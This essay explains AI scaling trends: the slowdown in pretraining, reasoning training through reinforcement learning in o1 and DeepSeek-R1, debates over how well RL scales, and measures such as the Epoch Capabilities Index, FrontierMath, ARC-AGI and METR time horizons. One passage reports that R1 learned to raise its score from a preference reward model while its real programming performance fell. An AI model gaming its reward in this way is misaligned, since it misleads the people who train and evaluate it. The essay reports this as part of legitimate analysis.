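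Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, predicted in December 2024 that "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He was speaking at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the quotation comes from the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He argued that compute keeps growing while there is only one internet, and he compared data to fossil fuel. But he gave no date, and he also said that the existing data could still take AI further, according to a news report that Low (2024) reposted. A month earlier he had made a stronger claim to Reuters, that the results of scaling up pretraining had already plateaued.

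He knew the research as well as anyone, but he was not neutral. He had left OpenAI that year to found Safe Superintelligence, which was working on an alternative to larger pretraining that he declined to describe.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Estimates of its training compute range from 10 to 20 times GPT-4's, or 1 to 1.3 OOMs. OpenAI had previously used about 100 times more compute for each whole-number step in the GPT series, so GPT-4.5 was roughly half a generation ahead of GPT-4, as its name suggests.

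GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. In OpenAI's tests, it answered 71% of the doctoral-level science questions in GPQA correctly, compared with 54% for GPT-4o. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics Olympiad, it scored 37%, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model trained to reason, scored 80% on GPQA and 87% on the mathematics exam.

GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its API, and it did so in July. It recommended switching to GPT-4.1, which was similar or better on many tasks and far cheaper to run.

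Coding may have mattered most to OpenAI, because Anthropic was winning customers there. Epoch AI analyst Josh You said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as a disaster.

Whether GPT-4.5 fell short of the scaling trend is a separate question. The Chinchilla formula predicts a loss 0.03 to 0.05 lower than GPT-4's, depending on the constants, which is about the same as the drop from Gopher to Chinchilla. Another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have exceeded that prediction.

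In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow used benchmarks to test whether larger pretraining still improves models. Meta released eight Llama 3 models of different sizes within eight months, so their methods were probably about equally efficient, and the differences between them should mostly reflect compute. The post extended their trend to ten times GPT-4's compute and found that GPT-4.5 did as well as predicted or better. The test is useful but perhaps too easy to pass, because a trend drawn from models that gain little from extra compute sets a low target. Ho and colleagues found such unusually small gains in the closely related Llama 3.1 models.

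### Why GPT-5 used less compute

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search, but probably used less training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI got more improvement per unit of compute by expanding post-training on a smaller model.

Until 2024, most language models received about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. Then developers found reasoning methods that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Suppose a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pretraining adds $400 million, while tripling the post-training adds $4 million for at least the same improvement. Epoch AI also estimated that the new methods could match a model's performance with a tenth of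 the pretraining compute, which would cut the total in this example from $202 million to $22 million. It warned that the factor of ten was rough, rested on limited data, and varied between benchmarks.

An advantage this large cannot last, because it depends on post-training being a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million spent on post-training would become $200 million in eight months, and tripling it would then cost as much as tripling the pretraining.

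OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time and the chips. In reasoning training, a model works through many practice tasks, which is slower and more expensive with a larger model, and researchers first have to experiment to find settings that work. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors and from the many people who had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

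OpenAI also needed its chips for other work. You estimated that it had about 500,000 of them at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the next step in the old series, would have taken at least 200,000 and probably more. That would have occupied about half the company's chips for three months, when, by one estimate, 44% of its compute was serving customers. You called the idea "pretty irresponsible".

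A simpler explanation is that larger pretraining no longer worked. xAI's Grok 4 gives this some support, because it used more compute than any other known model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result. Others suspected that the company lacked its competitors' better algorithms. Comparing models from different companies cannot settle the question, because they differ in much more than pretraining. A fair test would give a small and a large base model the same post-training, but no leading laboratory has published one at this scale.

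The two explanations predicted different behaviour once chips became plentiful. If pretraining had stopped working, companies would have no reason to scale it up again. If it had only become the more expensive option, they would do so as post-training caught up in cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, predicted a return to larger pretraining, though You did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but cautioned that a shortage of good text or practice tasks could prevent this.

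### The larger models of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Reinforcement learning is the main method used in reasoning training. The statement is evidence that OpenAI invested heavily in pretraining again, but OpenAI does not say how much of the improvement came from pretraining. It also gives no figure for Astra's size, training compute or training text.

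Anthropic's largest models of 2026 are even harder to assess. Claude Mythos Preview appeared in the spring, and Mythos 5 and Fable 5 followed in June. Analysts generally assume that these models are larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus models, but the company has not published their size or compute.

Prices offer some support for that assumption. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Mythos 5, twice what it charges for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, compared with $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5 at launch. Larger models cost more to run, so one would expect higher prices. But companies also charge more when customers will pay it, and newer machines can run large models more cheaply. GPT-4.5 cost 7.5 times as much as Astra per input token, but this does not mean it was the larger model.

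The sizes that circulate outside the companies are mostly calculations of what a developer could have trained with the chips it had. One version works as follows:

1. Assume that a developer used 200,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation. In a low-precision number format, each chip performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the run totals 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 60 times GPT-4's compute.
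2. Assume 120 training tokens for every parameter that the model uses on a token, a ratio well above Chinchilla's because mixture-of-experts models need more text. Compute is then 6 × N × 120N, which gives about 1.3 trillion such parameters.
3. Assume that the model uses an eighth of its parameters on each token. It then has about 10 trillion in total.

Each assumption can change the answer considerably. At the higher precision more common in training, the chips do half as many operations, and the model shrinks to about 7 trillion parameters. With 20 tokens per parameter instead of 120, it grows to about 25 trillion. The calculation also assumes about 155 trillion tokens of training text, near the top of the range that Villalobos and colleagues considered usable. A developer would probably need images, video, synthetic data or repeated text to reach that total.

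OpenAI returned to pretraining once it had far more chips than in early 2025. That fits the economic explanation better than the claim that larger base models had stopped improving, but OpenAI's announcement is much weaker evidence than a measured gain would be. Developers may also want a larger base model mainly because reasoning training works better on it, and the benefit of pretraining would then show up only after post-training.

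## Reasoning training and thinking time

A language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes. If it has to answer a long problem immediately, it must do all the work within the few tokens of the answer. Writing out its working first, in what researchers call a chain of thought, lets it do far more arithmetic and use each intermediate result when predicting later tokens. This is a clear case of unhobbling, because it changes how the model answers without changing its parameters. Aschenbrenner estimated that it could help on mathematics and reasoning problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in compute.

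In mid-2024, Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently in a chain of thought before it got stuck or went astray. He suspected that it had learned little about longer work from the web, because hardly anyone publishes a complete record of a month's reasoning. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to notice its errors, make plans and try alternatives. Three months later, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained in this way.

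### Learning from checked answers

In pretraining, the text already contains the correct next token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself, and the training software adjusts it according to a reward, a number that measures how well the attempt turned out. OpenAI did not publish the details of its method, but DeepSeek did. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from the base model of DeepSeek's V3 and trained it in a repeating cycle:

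1. The software gives the model a problem in mathematics, programming or logic and tells it to write its reasoning and then an answer.
2. The model makes 16 separate attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random.
3. A program checks the attempts, by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running code on test cases. Correct answers earn a reward, and so does putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. Nothing judges the reasoning itself.
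4. The software compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem.
5. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Limits on each adjustment stop the model from changing too abruptly.

The comparison in step 4 uses this formula:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

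Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. Guo and colleagues attributed V3's ability to produce plausible solutions for the training to select from to its pretraining text, which included a lot of mathematics and code.

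DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. It trained for 10,400 steps on 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total. Its score on AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematics Olympiad, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The training took 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3. That fits Aschenbrenner's guess that the base model already had most of the ability.

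The attempts also grew longer, although the software gave no reward for length. Longer attempts reached the right answer more often, so the training made them more common. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Guo and colleagues presented this as a strategy the model had developed by itself, but they also encouraged it by doubling the maximum length of an attempt to about 65,000 tokens at step 8,200. Both length and accuracy then jumped. Some of the web pages used to train V3 also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may already have seen similar reasoning.

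After this training, the model uses more tokens on harder problems without being given their difficulty. It tends to keep writing until it reaches an answer, which takes a few lines for a simple sum and thousands of tokens for a competition problem. Length doesn't always match difficulty, and R1 sometimes wrote far too much on easy questions.

R1-Zero was awkward to use because it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and followed only 46.6% of the prompts in an instruction-following test. DeepSeek made the finished R1 by adding readable examples, ordinary chatbot training and more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 83.3% on the instruction test and 79.8% on AIME, where it was only slightly better than R1-Zero.

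### What o1 gained

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o. The percentages in the table are for one attempt at each question.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 9% | 74% |
| Codeforces programming contests, percentile among human entrants | 11th | 89th |
| GPQA, doctoral-level science | 51% | 77% |
| MATH | 60% | 95% |
| MMLU, academic knowledge | 88% | 91% |

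The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. On some language tasks, human raters did not prefer an early version of o1 to GPT-4o. ARC Prize, which runs a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, found that o1's scores on the puzzles were modest compared with its results on mathematics and coding tests.

o1's AIME score rose further with more attempts at each problem, reaching 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000. OpenAI also published two charts, one showing the score rising steadily with the compute used in reinforcement learning and the other with test-time compute, the compute a model uses while working on a task.

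### The overhang in the forecast

Aschenbrenner had predicted large gains from test-time compute. He argued that models could already think well for a few minutes, so letting them think for months would release ability they had but could not use, which he called an overhang. To show its size, he assumed a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week.

| Tokens spent on a task | Equivalent human working time | OOMs above ChatGPT in 2024 |
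|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | 0 |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 3 |
| Millions | Several months | 4 |

He converted this into training compute with a result from Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). Jones trained AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, on the board game Hex and found that about 1.2 OOMs more compute during play made up for 1 OOM less in training. If language models behaved the same way, 4 OOMs of extra thinking would be worth 4 / 1.2 = 3.3 OOMs of pretraining. Aschenbrenner rounded the result to 3, very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This gain would be in addition to the 5 OOMs in his forecast.

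Jones was surprised by how little computation it took to replace training with thinking. His explanation was that training has to improve play in every position the program might meet, while thinking has to find a good move in only one. The same reasoning should apply to language models, but a Hex program can search through future moves and determine the winner from the rules, whereas most of a language model's tasks have no such rules.

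Much of the prediction came true quickly. A small amount of reinforcement learning was enough, and the models learned to correct their errors and did better when they thought longer. At first, the number of tokens also grew about as he expected. o1 used around 30 times (1.5 OOMs) as many tokens as its base model, and the correct mathematics solutions DeepSeek collected to train R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens.

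### Why tokens are not working time

The table's time column has held up less well, because a token does not represent a fixed amount of work. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written for Epoch AI. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. At 100 tokens a minute, the first run would represent about 7,200 hours of human work and the second about 830.

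People and models also gain differently from extra time. A software engineer paid for eight hours can usually finish a task about eight times as long as they could in one hour. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, pointed out that the results of AI agents in METR's tests improve as the agents use more tokens, but each addition helps less, and eventually the results stop improving.

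Extra attempts help most when there is a way to identify the good ones. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Under contest rules, with 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, because the contest's test cases identified the correct programs. An engineer designing a new system has no such test, so 10,000 drafts would only mean more to read.

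A model's context window also limits how much text it can take into account at once. OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol has a window of 1 million tokens. A task in the last row of Aschenbrenner's table would exceed it, so the model would have to continue from a shortened version of its own notes. Ord suspects that thinking beyond the window brings smaller gains, and notes that the usual scaling curves stop before that point.

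### The other unhobblings

Aschenbrenner counted longer context windows and scaffolding as unhobbling, along with training on human ratings and tool use. The context window grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 32,000 in GPT-4 and over a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a dictionary and grammar notes in its prompt, Gemini learned to translate from English into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers.

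Scaffolding is software that organises a model's work, for instance by having one copy make a plan, others propose solutions and another criticise them. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the real software problems in SWE-bench, and 14% to 23% with the scaffolding of Devin, an early coding agent.

Researchers compare these gains with larger training runs by estimating how much more compute the unimproved model would need to match the improved one. Epoch AI's estimate of 5 to 30 times depends heavily on the test. o1 beat GPT-4o by 65 percentage points on AIME and by 3 on MMLU, so the same training would appear to be worth far more compute on AIME than on MMLU.

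METR (2026) distinguishes between comparing agents' scores at the same spending and comparing the spending they need to reach the same score. The second comparison gives a number only if both agents can reach the score. If a base model fails a task however much compute it uses, no compute multiplier describes the gain from making it succeed. Even when both agents succeed, a single multiplier is accurate only if the saving is the same at every score.

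The multipliers also can't simply be combined. Scaffolding might improve an older model tenfold by making it plan and check its work, but reasoning training teaches a newer model some of the same habits, so scaffolding would improve it less. Aschenbrenner was right to leave unhobbling out of his total, and his conversion of thinking time into 3 OOMs of pretraining is a loose analogy at best.

### How far reinforcement learning scales

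Ord has argued since 2025 that reasoning training is approaching the point where further gains cost too much. He first tried to measure how much of the improvement came from the training itself. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at several lengths of reasoning, with its presumed base model. He attributed any advantage at the same length to the training and the rest to longer reasoning. Ord (2025) found that longer reasoning produced 82%, 63% and 92% of the gains on three benchmarks. These figures understate the effect of the training, because without it the base model could not have made good use of the extra length.

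In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (RL stands for reinforcement learning), Ord compared OpenAI's two o1 charts. Using 100 times as much compute to answer raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, about half the gain. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later OpenAI chart for o1 and its successor o3 fits this estimate, as the score rose from 26% to 88% when reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold.

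The likely cause is how little the model learns from each attempt. In pretraining, it gets feedback on its prediction of every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens and get a single score for all of them. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining does.

He then estimated how much more reinforcement learning another full step in the GPT series would take. Each step used to take 100 times more pretraining compute. He assumed that 1,000 times more thinking gives the same gain, and that reinforcement learning has to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking, so a full step would take 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Under the Hex rule that Aschenbrenner used, a step takes only about 250 times more thinking, and so about 60,000 times more reinforcement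 learning, which is still far beyond any company's means.

Ord argues that the early gains took little extra compute only because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning, the same advantage that made post-training attractive for GPT-5. By July 2025, Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to a chart from xAI. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply total training compute by 5.5.

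Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning works largely by making longer output useful, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and Ord estimated slopes from a handful of points. The rate of improvement also depends on the algorithm. In one study, a newer method improved more than twice as fast with added compute as GRPO, the method behind R1, though at much smaller scales than o1 or o3.

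If that advantage held for the largest models, Ord's factor of 10,000 would shrink to 100 and his factor of 1,000,000 to 1,000. With training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, a thousandfold increase would take four to five years, while the hundredfold increase that used to separate GPT models would take about three. Progress from reinforcement learning would be slow but far from over. Ord's point that reinforcement learning started with little compute does not depend on the slope, and it is the stronger part of his case.

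### What thinking costs

Developers pay for pretraining once and spread the cost over all users, but they pay for thinking each time someone asks a question. A model that writes 30 times as many tokens costs about 30 times as much to run. Ord concluded that future gains would mean ever larger bills for customers.

Epoch AI replied that the burden may be temporary, because the cost of any given ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In the FrontierMath example, GPT-5.2 cost more per token than o4-mini, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI adds that these figures may make small models trained on the output of larger ones look better than they are, because such models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

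Falling prices make existing abilities more affordable, but the forecast of automated AI researchers by 2027 depends on what each new ability costs when it first appears. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared what agents and people charge for the longest tasks that successive leading models could complete half the time. It found that the agents' cost had not risen relative to the human cost. When it limited spending on each task to 1/32 of what a person would cost, the length of those tasks still doubled about every three months. Ord, however, had earlier found moderate evidence that agents' hourly costs were rising exponentially. If Redwood's calculation is right, progress so far has not relied on increasingly expensive answers, and extra spending could add to it.

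### A single gain or a lasting trend

Part of the gain from reasoning training can happen only once. Base models had gained ability for years without being trained to work through problems. Developers added that training and made much of this ability usable with a few per cent more training compute. Models have already had this training in mathematics and programming contests, so no similarly easy improvement remains there.

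Developers can still extend reasoning training to other subjects, and Epoch AI thinks much of the effort since o3 has gone into this. Epoch AI also reports that models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning appears to be growing exponentially, which weakens Ord's suggestion that developers may no longer be able to turn compute into more intelligence. But reinforcement learning does not seem to be driving that growth, and further growth may require larger models.

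As with synthetic data, the method is hardest to extend to work that no program can check. To reward R1 for helpfulness, DeepSeek used a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. In one experiment the reward kept rising while R1's performance on programming contests fell, because R1 had learned to raise its score from the second model without giving better answers. Guo and colleagues therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final round of training. They also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where checking an attempt took too long, and R1 was not much better at it than V3.

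Longer tasks also take more computing. A task of a million tokens is over 160 times as long as DeepSeek's average mathematics solution. If R1-Zero's attempts averaged about the length of those solutions, repeating its 5.3 million attempts on million-token tasks would take about 17 million chip-hours, six times as many as V3's training took. The largest companies could afford that, and a better method might need fewer attempts. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from February 2026, Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", since new chips and better engineering would keep progress going for a while. He also thought that reinforcement learning would mostly improve abilities with checkable results, which leaves out much of what a remote worker does over several weeks.

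## How far measured ability has moved since GPT-4

Aschenbrenner expected a second jump in ability, as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, by the end of 2027. By December 2026, nearly four-fifths of the time between GPT-4's release and that date had passed. OpenAI released GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 one to three years apart, so each looked like a step up from the last. Leading companies have since released better models every few months, so a rise of the same size would look more gradual. Few tests can measure the rise over the whole period because, according to Epoch AI, the best models tend to come close to the maximum score on a benchmark within one to three years.

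### A common scale for different tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model, as Ho and colleagues did to estimate algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models as of September 2026. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners may have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

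expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

- C is the model's ability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly the expected score rises with ability.

For example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more points of ability to raise its score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and the same improvement takes about 35 points.

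Epoch AI's software searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. It ignores release dates and training compute, so it doesn't automatically rank newer or larger models higher. Epoch AI first adjusts the scores so that random guessing counts as zero and faulty questions don't hold good models below the maximum. If a model has several reasoning settings, Epoch AI uses its best score on each benchmark. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130, GPT-5 at 150, and every other score relative to those two.

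On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model, which calculates a range of plausible abilities for each AI model and uses the average as its score. Each refit can also change the scores of older AI models, so scores from different editions do not belong in one series.

### The record since GPT-4

All scores in the table come from the September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's data on leading models, before the change of method. The table lists selected models that had the highest score when they were released.

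| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
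| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The best score rose 36 points in a little over three years. More than a third of that gain came between June and December 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models and the record rose from 130 to 142.7. This is the closest the series comes to a sudden jump. From o1 to Fable 5, the record rose at a fairly steady 13 points a year.

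Epoch AI excludes models released before 2023 because it has too few results for them, so the index cannot be used to compare this rise with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 113, 13 points below GPT-4, and the leading models have gained nearly three times that difference since GPT-4. But GPT-3.5 was already much better than GPT-3, so the 13 points cover only part of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Other versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored up to five points higher, which would make the difference smaller.

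Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. It also finds that reasoning models have advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. This comparison exaggerates how much reasoning training contributed, because the slower series starts with GPT-4, an exceptional model that makes the progress after it look slow at first. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted little more than three months. The best score among models without reasoning training rose 11 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 a year later. These models were therefore improving quickly before and alongside the first reasoning models, which fits an acceleration that began five months before OpenAI released o1-mini.

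The scores don't follow physical training compute closely. Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, scored 146.9, while GPT-5 scored 150 with about an eighth as much compute. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, trained with about the same compute as GPT-3, scored 136.8, roughly ten points above GPT-4, although its interval is wide. Much of the gain since GPT-4 therefore comes from better methods and post-training, as Aschenbrenner expected, but the index cannot separate their effects.

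An ECI score is also a weak guide to practical work. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. Developers can also tune models to particular benchmarks, which would inflate their scores. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met its standard for an employee.

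### FrontierMath Tier 4

Individual benchmarks show a more dramatic change than the index. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch AI later put the error rate in those problems at 40%, and in June 2026 it replaced them with a corrected set of 43.

The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that month that Fable 5 had solved 88% of the corrected set and GPT-5.5 about 75%, a difference of about six problems. Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months before Fable 5, had scored below 10% in early 2026. Epoch AI ran all these models with the same supporting software and maximum reasoning effort, so set-up does not explain the gap. In September, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra, or 42 of the 43 problems.

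The change of problem set barely affects the trend. If 40% of the original problems could not be solved as written, a score of 5% would be about 8% of the solvable ones. The best score therefore rose from under a tenth of the problems to nearly all of them in 14 months, on problems meant to challenge professional mathematicians.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system has to infer how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2025, AI systems scored below 10%. In September 2026, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reported scores of 95% for Astra and 90% for Fable 5.1. The article included only benchmarks on which the two companies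 had tested their models in comparable ways.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the goal and the controls by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, who can solve all the games. The best model at release scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

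Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. It scored 99.9% on a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, points out that the second harness may better reflect how people use the model in ChatGPT. But OpenAI's launch chart compared the 99.9% with scores from older models run under less favourable conditions, so it overstated Astra's gain over them. Only the 62.7% is suitable for measuring the trend, and it is still twice what Opus 5 scored six weeks earlier.

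In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called the result a significant step up for leading models. The ECI formula gives a rough idea of how unusual it was. At 14 points a year, general ability would have risen by about 7 points between March and September. For a 7-point rise to lift the score from 0.5% to 62.7%, the benchmark would need a slope about four times as steep as ARC-AGI's. So either the models improved much faster at this kind of game than in general, or the scoring exaggerated the change. Both are plausible, and the scoring could exaggerate gains because a system that finishes a game slowly gets little credit.

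### What a full score hides

A saturated benchmark shows that models can now do tasks they recently could not, but it can barely measure further gains. By the ECI formula, a model with an ability of 165 should score about 98% on ARC-AGI, and a model 10 points better should score 99.8%, even though the second model might be far more useful.

The same formula can make steady progress look like a leap. As ability rises from 135 to 155, which takes about 17 months at the recent pace, the expected score on ARC-AGI goes from 10% to 88%. Scores on this benchmark would barely move, then surge, then barely move again, while ability rose at a constant rate. Benchmark designers strengthen the effect by choosing problems that current models fail, so new tests tend to start near zero. Several surges in a row therefore do not mean that progress is accelerating.

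Scores can also miss gains in speed. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate an ordinary computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7%. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and Sol roughly 75. The time saved might matter more to a customer than the seven-point gain.

The models that reached the top of the mathematics and puzzle tests score far below the maximum on other tests. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Astra scored 41.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, according to Journal du Net. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon held the record at 53.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. In July, Epoch AI introduced a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with repeated attempts,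 and concluded that they struggle to learn from experience. That result predates Astra, but it concerns an ability that new employees use every day.

FrontierMath has answers that a program can check, and each ARC-AGI game has a definite end. Both therefore suit reinforcement learning, as did the mathematics and programming tasks on which models improved earlier. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski explain why saturation is less alarming than it seems, but they also discuss a gap between benchmarks and reality. New tests can replace saturated ones, but they will narrow that gap only if they include work that is harder to mark.

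### How METR measures a time horizon

METR avoids some of these problems by measuring tasks in time. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. The method has four steps:

1. METR collects tasks with results it can check, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from a few seconds of work to many hours.
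2. It gives each task a length. For many tasks, it pays people with relevant skills to do the work and records how long they take. For others, it estimates the time.
3. It has each AI agent attempt the tasks, usually several times each, and records the successes and failures.
4. It fits a curve to the agent's chance of success against the length of the task.

The curve has the same S shape as the one in the ECI, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis. It can be written as

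p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and s is how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR takes the 80% horizon from the same curve, at the shorter task length where p is 0.8.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports, from METR's data file, that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These figures imply that s is about 0.6. On that curve, the model has a 90% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 18 minutes, and about a one-in-three chance of completing a 40-hour task. An employer who cannot easily check the work would care more about the 90% horizon than the 50% horizon.

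The horizon measures task difficulty by how long people need, not how long the agent runs. An agent may finish a 12-hour task in one hour. A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do half of all work that takes a person 12 hours. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a result that can be checked. The people who set the times were new to each project, so an experienced employee who knows the code would often be much faster.

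### The rise from minutes to hours

The table gives METR's estimates and the number of times the horizon has doubled since GPT-4. The first three estimates come from the table METR published in January 2026, and the rest from its later data.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 4.1 |
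| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 5.9 |
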